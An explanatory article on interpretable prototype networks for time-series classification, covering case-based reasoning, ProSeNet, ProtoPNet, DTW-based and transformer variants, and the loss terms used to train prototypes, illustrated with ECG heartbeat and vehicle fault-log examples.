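# Case-based reasoning with learned prototypes in time series models

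## Time series, case-based reasoning and built-in explanations

A prototype network is a neural network that compares a new input with a small set of learned examples, called prototypes, and computes its output from the similarities. When the inputs are time series, which are sequences of measurements in time order, a prototype might be a typical heartbeat or a typical run of fault codes from a car. Because the output is computed from these comparisons, a person can look at them to see where it came from, without a second method to explain the network afterwards. Researchers disagree about how much people learn from looking at the comparisons.

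A time series may have one channel (univariate) or several (multivariate). Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, write it as a matrix X with d rows, one for each channel, and T columns, one for each time step. Classification means finding a function f: ℝ^(d×T) → {1, …, C} that assigns each series to one of C classes, and a computer learns f from a training set of series with their correct labels. Forecasting starts from the same kind of input but predicts the series' later values. People want explanations of forecasts too. García-García and Hidalgo (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, observe that machine-learning forecasters can beat classical econometric models but are hard to audit or to use for policy.

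For example, a program might have to label a few seconds of an electrocardiogram (ECG) as showing a normal, early or missed heartbeat. An ECG records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. In a normal beat, the trace shows a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers fire, then a tall, narrow spike, the QRS complex, as the lower chambers (the ventricles) follow. According to CV Physiology's *Abnormal Rhythms*, a normal rhythm runs at 60 to 100 beats a minute, with a spike after every P wave. An early beat starts in the ventricles, and its spike comes too soon and looks wide and misshapen. A missed beat appears as a P wave with no spike after it. In one variety, the interval between P wave and spike lengthens over several beats, for instance from 0.16 to 0.24 seconds, until a spike is missing. Patients cannot tell these beats apart by feel, because the main symptom of an early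 beat, according to Merck Manuals' *Ventricular Premature Beats*, is the sense that the heart has skipped one.

The *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) contains 48 real recordings on which such a program could be tried. Each is about half an hour long and has two channels sampled 360 times a second, so three seconds of one recording make a matrix of 2 rows and 1,080 columns. Two cardiologists reviewed every recording independently, and the database holds about 110,000 labelled beats. The three-way task simplifies what the cardiologists did. Because a missed beat leaves no beat to label, examples of missed beats would have to come from the cardiologists' separate notes on rhythm.

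### Encoders and latent space

Subtracting one trace from another at every time step is a poor way to compare them. If two heartbeats are identical except that one is shifted by a twentieth of a second, their spikes don't line up, and the measured difference is large.

Neural networks get around the problem with an encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Training adjusts the encoder to produce vectors that are useful for the task, and inputs with the same label then tend to have vectors that are close together. The space containing these vectors is called the latent space. The network treats two heartbeats as similar if they are close together in this space, even if their traces look different. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, used an encoder that compressed a 784-pixel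 image of a handwritten digit into 40 numbers. The individual numbers don't necessarily correspond to features a person would name, so an encoder for heartbeats may not have a single number for the width of the spike or the time since the last beat.

An ordinary deep network passes this vector through further layers and outputs, say, a probability of 0.97 for "early". Anyone with the file can print every weight and repeat every multiplication, but still won't understand why the network produced that output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both proprietary models and functions too complicated for any human to comprehend. Deep networks tend to be black boxes in the second sense.

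The network can produce the same output for good or bad reasons. It may have labelled a beat "early" because of the wide spike, or because of some quirk in one person's recordings, if that person happened to have many early beats. Moody and Mark warn that two of their records, 201 and 202, come from the same subject and belong on the same side of any split between training and test data. If they were separated, a network that had only learned to recognise the subject could score well on the test, and its "early" labels would look the same as those from a network that had learned to detect the arrhythmia.

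### Case-based reasoning

The idea of deciding by comparison is older than these networks. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace it to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding, and name as the first system of the kind CYRUS, a question-answering program that Janet Kolodner built at Yale in the early 1980s. To solve a new problem, one remembers a similar earlier problem and reuses what one knows about it. Their first example is a physician who examines a patient, remembers another from two weeks before, and carries over the diagnosis and the treatment. They describe the method as a cycle:

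1. Retrieve the stored case or cases most similar to the new one.
2. Reuse what those cases contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal: test it, in the world or with a teacher, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever seems likely to help with later problems.

A program for the heartbeat task would retrieve a stored trace that resembles the new one and propose the stored trace's label, "early", for the new trace. A cardiologist would check the label and correct it if it was wrong, and the program would add the new trace to its store.

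Classification needs only a simple form of case-based reasoning. In what Aamodt and Plaza call exemplar-based reasoning, the class of the most similar past case becomes the answer, without adaptation. They would not call a list of feature values with a class label a typical case, because they expect a case to have richer content and structure. Prototype networks carry out two of the four steps in Aamodt and Plaza's cycle, retrieving and reusing at every prediction. Revising and retaining fall mostly to the people who retrain the network.

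Aamodt and Plaza add that the physician's earlier patient is a good guide only if the physician remembered that patient because of important symptoms, not hair colour. To meet this condition, some case-based systems of their time used explicit medical or technical knowledge to work out why two cases matched. In a prototype network, the encoder determines what counts as similar in a way that people cannot read.

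### From stored cases to learned prototypes

The simplest case-based classifier is k-nearest neighbours. It keeps every training case, measures the distance from a new input to each one, and takes a vote among the k closest. On the MIT-BIH recordings, it would keep about 110,000 heartbeats. The neighbours serve as an explanation, but they change from one input to the next, and no one can look through 110,000 heartbeats to find out what the classifier relies on in general.

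A prototype network keeps a few reference points instead. Li and colleagues used 15 prototypes for 55,000 training images. Each was a vector in the latent space, and training adjusted these vectors and the encoder together, so the network learned the examples and the measure of similarity at the same time. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, see several benefits in keeping only a few. Predictions are easier to compare because they all refer to the same small set, which also gives an overview of data that may be thousands of times larger. A domain expert can also review and change the prototypes, which restores a little of the "revise" step. The drawback is that a few prototypes may not cover all the variation in the data. If early beats come in five shapes and the network has two prototypes for them, some early beats will resemble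 neither very closely.

The word "prototype" can mislead because it has several uses. In Li and colleagues' work, a prototype lies very close to a real training example or coincides with one. In few-shot learning, where a model must learn a class from a handful of examples, a prototype is often the average of their encodings and need not correspond to anything recognizable. Małkus and colleagues point out that some writers on time series use the word for a whole series and others for a piece of one. Prototype networks all compare their inputs with learned reference points, which may stand for a whole sequence or for a segment, a run of consecutive time steps.

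The basic design comes from Li and colleagues, who placed a layer of prototypes after the encoder and computed the output from the distances to them. They also trained a decoder, a second network that turns latent vectors back into images, so that people could see what each prototype looked like. On handwritten digits, this network classified 99.22% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. On pictures of cars, the figures were 93.5% and 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

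In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) let each prototype represent part of an image, such as a sparrow's head, so that different parts of a new image could match different prototypes. Their network, ProtoPNet, dropped the decoder, which had failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Instead, they replaced each prototype with the encoding of the nearest training patch of the same class, a step they called projection, and used that patch as the prototype's picture.

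The first versions for time series and other sequences followed in 2019. In *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019) kept the decoder, added a penalty for prototypes that are too close together, and applied the design to the heartbeats and breathing of preterm infants. Ming and colleagues built ProSeNet, which combines projection with a recurrent encoder that reads a sequence step by step. Later, Małkus and colleagues adapted ProtoPNet to series with many channels. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) presents a classifier that keeps the example-based interpretation of ProSeNet and related models and adds a forecaster to account for what came before each segment.

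### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

An explanation is built-in if it consists of quantities that the model uses to compute its output. Other writers call such explanations intrinsic, inherent, ante-hoc or in-process. The similarity scores of a prototype network are built-in because changing a prototype's score changes the result of the calculation, unless that prototype's weight is zero. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. *CoLaX* (2026), in its survey of related work, notes that post-hoc methods leave the model's predictive mechanism unaltered. Common forms are the saliency map, which scores each time step for its influence on the output, and the surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complicated one.

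A case-based explanation can be post-hoc. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) introduces Native Guide, a method for explaining the outputs of an already trained classifier. Given a heartbeat that the classifier has labelled normal, Native Guide finds the most similar training example of another class and copies a stretch of it into the heartbeat, lengthening the stretch until the classifier changes its label. A cardiologist can then compare the original and altered heartbeats, much as with a prototype network. But Native Guide retrieves the training example only after the classifier has labelled the heartbeat, so the classifier does not use that example when choosing the label.

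Rudin, a co-author of the networks of Li and Chen, made the best-known general case for building the explanation into the model. She argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched a black box completely would be the same function, making the black box unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot know where. An inherently interpretable model provides an explanation that is faithful to what it computes, often without losing accuracy, so Rudin argues that people should prefer such models when the stakes are high. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) take the same view of medicine in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, and add that prototypes suit clinicians, who often recall typical cases themselves. That may be so, and it is a reason to run a trial, but a resemblance to how doctors think does not itself show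 that prototypes help them.

Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations seems sound, but it does not show that built-in explanations are right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply directly to Rudin that inherent interpretability is a claim that has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc method. For example, researchers had taken attention weights, which a model assigns to parts of its input, for a ready-made explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on it. In a prototype network, a reader can follow every step from the similarity scores to the label, but the encoder's steps from the raw trace to the latent vector are as opaque as in any other deep network. Li and colleagues called their network's explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes", but conceded in their conclusion that their design lets people trace the path to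 a classification only in part. Nearly a decade later, *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026), which describes a prototype classifier for multivariate series, still lists among its limitations that feature extraction "remains implicit".

Any such explanation can be judged by how faithfully it reflects what the model actually computed and by whether it helps a person, for instance to catch an error or to know when to overrule the model. An explanation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanation system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but the highlights would misrepresent the classifier's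 reasons every time. A printout of all the model's weights would be entirely faithful but would help nobody.

Helpfulness and faithfulness also require different experiments. To test whether explanations help people, researchers give them a task and measure how well they do it. Faithfulness is harder to measure. Researchers can't simply ask people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They rely instead on indirect tests, such as erasing the part of the input that supposedly mattered and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may not all measure the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass all of them, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation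 is for particular models and inputs.

Suppose a prototype network labels a trace "early" and displays the prototype that contributed most, a real early beat from the training data, with a high similarity score. The cardiologist sees two wide spikes and agrees. The score did drive the output, but the vectors for the two recordings may be close together because of the wide spikes or because both recordings picked up the same electrical hum. The cardiologist would see the same score and picture in either case.

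## How a model classifies a whole sequence by comparing it with prototypes

ProSeNet, the network that Ming and colleagues built for sequences, compares the whole input with each prototype at once. The calculation is short enough to do by hand:

1. An encoder turns the series into a single vector, e.
2. For each prototype pᵢ, a vector of the same length as e, the network computes a similarity score aᵢ = exp(−‖e − pᵢ‖²), where ‖e − pᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors.
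3. Every class has a weight for every prototype. The network multiplies each similarity by its weight and adds up the products to get the class's score.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1.

The encoder is a recurrent network, such as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a vector called the hidden state and updates it with each new measurement. ProSeNet uses the hidden state after the last step as e. Series of 200 and 2,000 steps therefore become vectors of the same length, and no number in the vector corresponds to a particular time step. A bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) also processes the series backwards.

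Ming and colleagues chose the other steps to make the output easier to read. The exponential in step 2 keeps every similarity between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two vectors are identical and a number near 0 means they are far apart. The 2017 image network that ProSeNet builds on passed the squared distances directly to its last layer, so larger numbers meant worse matches and had no upper limit.

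ProSeNet also has no negative weights. A prototype can only add to a class's score, so every line of an explanation is a reason in favour of some class. In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues began training with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class, so a reader has to keep track of evidence both for and against each class. Excluding negative weights restricts the model less than one might expect, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to all of one prototype's weights therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 give the same probabilities as 1.5, 0 and 0.

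Training penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes the less useful ones towards zero. Ideally, each prototype then counts towards only one class, so a person can describe it with a single label, such as "early beat".

### A heartbeat worked through

Suppose a network for the heartbeat task has one prototype each for normal, early and missed beats, and each prototype has a weight only for its own class. The squared distances from a new trace's vector to the three prototypes are 0.1, 1.2 and 2.3.

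| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Class score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.905 | 2.0 | 1.81 | 0.65 |
| Early | 1.2 | 0.301 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Missed | 2.3 | 0.100 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The network labels the trace "normal". The table explains this label because it shows the whole calculation after the encoder has produced its vector. Deleting the normal prototype reduces the score for "normal" to 0, which changes the probabilities to 0.23, 0.49 and 0.28 and the label to "early".

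A full list of dozens of prototypes is tedious to read, so Ming and colleagues show only the most similar ones. For a restaurant review that praises the pizza but complains about slow service, they list two prototypes, one with a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 for "negative", the other with a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives contributions of 1.45 and 0.33 to the negative score. The unlisted prototypes also contribute, so a short list is a good summary only if their contributions are close to zero.

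The probabilities can mislead a reader who sees them without the similarities. If a trace is pure noise and its vector is far from all three prototypes, every score is close to 0 and each class gets a probability of about a third. A trace with the same high score for all three classes would also get a third for each. The weights also limit how high a probability can be. In this example, even a trace identical to the normal prototype and completely unlike the other two would get a probability of only 0.79 for the normal class.

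### ProSeNet's results in 2019

Ming and colleagues also tested ProSeNet on heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, though not on the three-way task above. They cut the recordings into single beats and sorted them into five groups: normal, two kinds of early or otherwise misplaced beat, a fusion of normal and ventricular beats, and unknown. They trained the network on about 87,000 beats and tested it on about 21,000. They started with 30 prototypes and, after training, dropped those whose largest weight was less than a tenth of the largest weight in the network, which left 23.

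| Measure (%) | ProSeNet with Bi-LSTM encoder | Ordinary Bi-LSTM | Residual convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.7 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Average precision | 85.0 | 90.0 | 86.3 |
| Average recall | 92.6 | 89.3 | 90.0 |

ProSeNet and the ordinary Bi-LSTM differ in accuracy by about 60 beats in the test set. But most heartbeats are normal, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model classifies the rare ones. Precision is the share of beats given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of beats in a class that the model labels correctly. ProSeNet had lower average precision and higher average recall, which suggests that it caught more of the unusual beats but raised more false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who has to check the alarms. Ming and colleagues do not mention keeping each patient's beats in either the training set or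 the test set, not both, so part of the models' scores may come from recognising patients.

Two cardiologists agreed that the prototypes were meaningful. One prototype showed a premature ventricular beat with a long pause, and another showed a junctional escape beat, with a long flat line where a beat had dropped out.

The second test on machine data used fault logs from about 12,000 vehicles. Each log lists the trouble codes recorded by a vehicle's computer. The task was to predict which of 92 codes would come next. ProSeNet, with 100 prototypes, placed 47.3% of the later faults among its top five predictions, compared with 47.9% for an LSTM of the same size. ProSeNet scored slightly higher on mean average precision, which also depends on how high the correct codes rank, at 0.759 against 0.751. The logs averaged only 2.31 events, so the results provide little evidence of how well the model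 reads long sequences.

In one car's fault log, two codes kept recurring, and ProSeNet gave a risk of 0.17 for P2187, a fuel-system fault that the car had never had. The three closest prototypes were all linked to P2187, and a mechanic could look at those earlier cases. Because a car can have several faults at once, the network used a sigmoid instead of softmax, giving each fault its own probability. A sigmoid returns at least 0.5 for any score of zero or more, so non-negative weights alone cannot produce a risk of 0.17. The trained network presumably added a constant to each score, which the published formula omits but a complete explanation would have to include. With a sigmoid, the ban on negative weights also becomes a real restriction, because no prototype can lower the risk of a fault.

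### How many prototypes?

Ming and colleagues measured how the number of prototypes affects accuracy on protein sequences and restaurant reviews, not on heartbeats. Accuracy rose steeply at first, then levelled off at about 100 prototypes for the proteins, which came from 100 families, and about 40 for the reviews. They suggest starting with one prototype per class and adding more until the improvement is too small to matter.

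Adding prototypes does not guarantee more variety. When there were more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes, training often produced near-duplicates unless a penalty kept the prototypes apart. If two prototypes showed the same early beat, the model would split the credit for a classification between them, and a cardiologist would learn nothing new from the second.

### Other measures of similarity

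A network can convert the same distance into a score in several ways. ProtoPNet uses a log-ratio, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d² is the squared distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Other models use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine equals 1 − d²/2, so all three measures can be compared directly:

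| Squared distance | ProSeNet's exponential | Log-ratio | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 2.40 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 0.301 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 2.3 | 0.100 | 0.36 | −0.15 |
| 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.22 | −1.00 |

All three rank the prototypes in the same order, but the gaps between their scores differ. The log-ratio rises very steeply when two vectors almost coincide and falls slowly when they are far apart, so poor matches keep contributing to the result. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of its own species and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow. These scores imply squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31, which ProSeNet's formula would turn into 0.98 and 0.74. The correct species seems to win clearly on the log-ratio scores but fairly narrowly on ProSeNet's, although both sets of scores come from the same distances.

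When the vectors differ in length, cosine similarity can also change the order of the prototypes. A cosine of 1 then means only that two vectors point in the same direction, not that they are identical.

The main argument against Euclidean distance is that it loses its meaning for vectors with many entries, because all points are far from one another in a space with enough dimensions (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024, *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*). Computing similarity as the exponential of the negative squared distance magnifies the problem. If two vectors of 64 numbers differ by 0.3 in every position, their squared distance is 5.76 and their similarity is 0.003. One remedy is a Gaussian prototype, which has a learned spread as well as a learned centre. A prototype for a varied class can then respond to inputs at some distance, while one for a uniform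 class responds only to close matches. ProSeNet's formula in effect gives every prototype the same fixed spread.

Experiments have not settled which measure is best. *This Looks Better than That* (2024), which uses the *ProtoPNeXt* framework for image models, reports that cosine similarity tended to be more accurate than Euclidean distance with all six encoders tried. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023), however, a score based on Euclidean distance did best overall. The second paper adds prototypes to already trained networks, and the best measure may well depend on whether the encoder could adapt to it during training.

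### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) can compare the series directly, without a latent space. It lets parts of a sequence stretch so that similar features line up. For example, the sequences 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, 5, 0, 0 contain the same spike one step apart. Subtracting them step by step gives a squared distance of 50. DTW pairs the first two zeros of the first sequence with the first zero of the second, then spike with spike, then the last zero of the first sequence with the last two zeros of the second, so the total distance is 0.

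To find the cheapest pairing, a computer fills in a table. The entry h[i, j] is the lowest cost of aligning the first i points of one series with the first j points of the other:

h[i, j] = δ(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min(h[i−1, j], h[i, j−1], h[i−1, j−1])

Here δ(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the penalty for pairing two points, usually their squared difference. The three terms inside the minimum correspond to moving forward in the first series, in the second, or in both.

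For many years, the usual way to classify a time series was to find its nearest neighbour by dynamic time warping (DTW). This works with very few examples, but its measure of similarity does not improve with training. *Bridging Neural Networks and Dynamic Time Warping for Adaptive Time Series Classification* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns DTW's table of cumulative costs into a trainable network. The method first shortens each prototype by merging neighbouring points that are nearly equal, so 0, 5, 0, 0 becomes 0, 5, 0. One input point then rarely needs to match several prototype points, so the method drops the option h[i, j−1], which allows such matches. Each new set of costs now depends only on the set from the previous time step, as in a recurrent network. Training can adjust the prototypes' values and a linear transformation of the input. A softmax over the negative distances gives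 each prototype a share, and a class's score is the sum of its prototypes' shares.

A person can plot such a prototype directly because it is a short series. But the plot alone is not a full explanation. Training changes the prototype's values, so it may no longer match any real recording. The network also keeps only the latest costs, so a person has to recalculate the alignment to see which points the network paired.

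The approach did best when training data were scarce. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeats in five classes, the network reached 84.0% accuracy with 1% of the training data, almost the same as nearest-neighbour DTW (84.2%) and far above an LSTM (70.2%). With all the training data, it reached 95.6%, against 92.4% for nearest-neighbour DTW and 93.2% for the LSTM. Qu and colleagues ran this comparison on six datasets. With all the training data, their network ranked first on two, and convolutional methods ranked first on the other four.

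### ProtoPGTN: a different encoder and distance

*ProtoPGTN* (Huang, Guo and Luk, 2025) replaces the recurrent encoder with two transformers, networks that directly relate every position in the input to every other position. One relates time steps and the other relates channels. A gate sets how much each contributes for a given input, and the model compresses the result into a vector of 128 numbers. It then compares this vector with five prototypes per class, using cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance.

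Huang and colleagues argue that cosine similarity suits time series because two signals can have the same pattern at different magnitudes. This argument is incomplete, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the latent vector, and doubling the height of a heartbeat doesn't necessarily just double its latent vector. In their tests on 35 multivariate datasets, average accuracy was 64.2% with cosine similarity and 59.4% with Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity was more accurate on 19 datasets, less accurate on 12 and tied on four, and two datasets account for nearly half of the difference in the averages. The same encoder averaged 68.35% with an ordinary output layer and no prototypes, so using prototypes with cosine similarity lowered accuracy by about four percentage points here.

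The larger comparison covered 165 datasets. On the multivariate datasets where every model produced a result, ProtoPGTN averaged 67.7%, compared with 66.0% for ProtoPLSTM, an earlier prototype model, and 77.1% and 78.1% for two networks without prototypes. On the 30 univariate datasets tabulated in the paper, ProtoPGTN averaged 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for ProtoPLSTM and 76.5% for a plain network of three fully connected layers. ProtoPGTN's clearest advantage is its smaller size. Training it on recordings with 1,345 channels took about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, while ProtoPLSTM would have needed an estimated five terabytes.

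Huang and colleagues name lower accuracy as a limitation and note that results can be unstable. On one dataset of speech sounds, accuracy fell to 2.56%, about the level of guessing. They do not list the encoder's opacity as a limitation, but their illustrations show why it matters. A test recording of speech movements scores 0.95 to 0.97 against three prototypes of the correct class and about 0.10 against three of another class. Beside each score, a red box marks the stretch of one channel that most resembles the prototype. But the model computes each score from the vector for the entire recording, with all nine channels, so the box does not show what produced the score.

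### PDFTime: prototypes in stages

PDFTime, the 2026 classifier from *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, combines convolutions of several widths with a transformer encoder and also uses cosine similarity. It has no learned weights between prototypes and classes. Each class's score is log Σ exp(similarity/T), summed over that class's prototypes, where T controls how strongly the best match dominates. Softmax cancels the logarithm, so the probability of the class "early" is its prototypes' share of the total of exp(similarity/T) over all prototypes. This is even easier to read than ProSeNet's weighted sum, because every prototype counts by the same rule.

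The model's designers describe classification as a series of stages that move from coarse distinctions to fine ones. The main version has two stages, one with two prototypes per class and the other with three, and the model learns to classify at both. After training, only the final stage makes predictions. Both stages therefore help shape the encoder, but a cardiologist looking at one heartbeat would see a single round of comparisons.

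On ten multivariate datasets, PDFTime averaged 78.3%, compared with 76.9% for the best competitor. This lead came entirely from large gains on two datasets, one of handwriting and one of road traffic. The competitor averaged slightly higher on the other eight. On 128 univariate datasets, PDFTime averaged 94.6% and had the best or joint-best score on 80. The baseline figures came from earlier publications, so differences in procedure may explain part of the margin.

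Replacing PDFTime's prototypes with a linear output layer lowered its average accuracy on the ten datasets to 75.4%. Prototypes therefore improved PDFTime's accuracy, whereas they reduced ProtoPGTN's. One possible reason is that ProtoPGTN regularly replaces its prototypes with the encodings of real recordings, while PDFTime's are running averages of many encodings and can take whatever values best represent a class. However, an average of encodings doesn't correspond to any single recording that could be shown to the reader. The designers call the link between the model's reasoning and the physical signals "direct and lossless", which is inconsistent with their admission that feature extraction is still implicit.

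## How prototypes are trained and tied to real recordings

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training set, where p is the probability the network gave the correct class. For a single heartbeat, −log p is 0.43 when p is 0.65 and 0.05 when p is 0.95.

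Cross-entropy depends on the prototypes only through these probabilities. If a vector that resembles no real heartbeat happens to separate early beats from normal ones, the loss does not push it to look more like a real one. When Li and colleagues trained their network only to classify and reconstruct pictures of cars, the prototypes no longer looked like real cars. Cross-entropy also does not prevent the near-duplicates that Ming and colleagues found in networks with many prototypes. Prototypes can end up at the edges of the data, where they represent extreme cases instead of typical ones.

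### Keeping prototypes close to the data

Li and colleagues added two terms to the loss, which Ming and colleagues call evidence and clustering:

Evidence = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

Clustering = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

Here f(xᵢ) is the encoder's vector for training example i, and there are n examples and m prototypes. The evidence term is the average, over the prototypes, of the squared distance from each prototype to its nearest example. The clustering term is the average, over the examples, of the squared distance from each example to its nearest prototype.

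The two terms look alike but catch different faults. Suppose the latent space is a line and three training examples lie at 1, 2 and 9:

| Positions of the prototypes | Evidence | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 16.3 |
| 1.5, 9 and 20 | 40.4 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 9 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the first row, both prototypes coincide with real examples, but neither is near the example at 9. In the second row, every example has a prototype close by, but the prototype at 20 doesn't represent any example. Only the third row scores well on both terms. The same thing happened with the car pictures. The prototypes looked unreal without the evidence term, and when the clustering term was removed, some of them resembled each other and the set did not cover all the data.

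Both terms ignore the labels, so an early beat that lies right beside a normal prototype satisfies the clustering term. Chen and colleagues assigned each of ProtoPNet's prototypes to a class before training, counted only prototypes of the correct class in the clustering term, and added a separation term. For a network that compares whole series, it would be:

Separation = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖², with the minimum over prototypes of the wrong classes

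The minus sign means that training lowers the loss by increasing the distance from each example to the nearest prototype of another class. Researchers usually give this term a small weight. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) used 0.0004 for separation and 0.004 for clustering on ECGs, and 0.08 and 0.8 on audio. One reason may be that neighbouring classes sometimes look alike, and a strong separation term would force the encoder to exaggerate the difference. ProSeNet has no separation term because its prototypes have no class until the learned weights assign them one.

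### Keeping prototypes apart

A diversity term penalises prototypes that are too close together. The version in ProSeNet is:

Diversity = Σ max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)², summed over all pairs of prototypes

For heartbeats, Ming and colleagues set the threshold d_min to 2. Two prototypes at a distance of 0.5 then add 2.25 to the loss, two at a distance of 1.5 add 0.25, and two at a distance of 3 add nothing. The threshold suits ProSeNet's similarity measure because two prototypes at a distance of 2 have a similarity of only 0.018, so a heartbeat is rarely very similar to both. Removing the term lowered accuracy on protein sequences for every number of prototypes they tried, but on reviews the term helped only when there were many prototypes.

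ProSeNet's complete loss is a weighted sum:

Loss = cross-entropy + λ_c·clustering + λ_e·evidence + λ_d·diversity + λ₁·(total size of the last layer's weights)

Designers have to choose the λs, and their choices vary a lot. Ming and colleagues gave evidence a weight of 1 for heartbeats and 0.1 for vehicle faults, and switched clustering off for proteins. They suggest choosing the values by cross-validation, which means trying several and keeping those that work best on held-out data. But if the values are judged only by accuracy, cross-validation cannot detect prototypes that lead to accurate predictions but are useless to someone inspecting them.

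Recent models use the same training terms with small changes. *ProtoPointNet* (2026), a classifier for dental scans, applies the diversity term only to prototypes of the same class, and adds a coverage term that pulls every prototype towards at least one example of its class in each batch. Song and colleagues push prototypes towards right angles to each other instead of setting a minimum distance between them. They also borrow a term from the earlier ProtoECGNet that draws together the prototypes of diagnoses that often occur in the same patient.

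Even when prototypes are far apart, some may be assigned many more examples than others. *BoundAD* (2026), a method for detecting anomalies in time series, therefore measures the share uₖ of normal examples assigned to each of its K prototypes and penalises the difference between these shares and 1/K. Equal shares suit a model of normal behaviour better than the heartbeat task, where most beats are normal and a prototype for a rare arrhythmia should match few of them.

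Prototypes can also be trained without gradients. According to *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, PDFTime initializes each class's prototypes as random orthogonal vectors, then updates them as running averages of encodings. The classification loss therefore trains the encoder and affects the prototypes only indirectly, through the encodings.

### Slow hearts and paused breathing in preterm infants

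Gee and colleagues tested a diversity penalty on recordings from neonatal intensive care. Many preterm infants have episodes in which the heart slows (bradycardia) or breathing stops (apnea), and both can deprive organs of oxygen. The ECG data came from a public database and from one infant whose heart the hospital had monitored for about ten weeks. Each trace lasted 15 seconds, with the event in the middle. The dataset had 1,039 normal traces (over 100 beats a minute), 634 with mild bradycardia (80 to 100) and 438 with moderate or severe bradycardia (under 80).

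The network's input was a picture of each trace, much like what a clinician would see on a screen. The rest of the design followed Li and colleagues, with ten prototypes. The loss contained cross-entropy, reconstruction error, evidence, clustering and the new penalty:

Penalty = 1 / (log D + ε), where D = (1/m) Σⱼ min ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖², with the minimum over i > j

D is roughly the average squared distance from a prototype to its nearest neighbour, and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The penalty falls slowly as the prototypes move apart, from 0.43 when D is 10 to 0.22 when D is 100 and 0.14 when D is 1,000. Unlike ProSeNet's version, it never reaches zero. The published formula works as intended only if D is greater than 1. When D is just below 1, the penalty becomes a large negative number, so training would favour keeping prototypes close together.

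| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy on ECG (%) | Accuracy on breathing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 ± 0.1 | 81.4 ± 3.6 |
| 500 | 92.7 ± 1.0 | 82.3 ± 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 92.4 ± 1.3 | 77.1 ± 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 93.1 ± 0.4 | 80.2 ± 2.5 |

With the penalty, accuracy on the ECGs rose by one percentage point. The breathing task was to sort 60-second recordings by the length of the longest pauses. There, a penalty weight of 500 raised accuracy by 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs, and larger weights lowered it. The diversity of the prototypes may explain the difference. Gee and colleagues scored neighbour diversity on a scale where 1 means that every prototype has a different nearest training recording. On the ECGs, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.90. On the breathing task, it was already 0.96 without the penalty, so there was hardly any duplication to remove.

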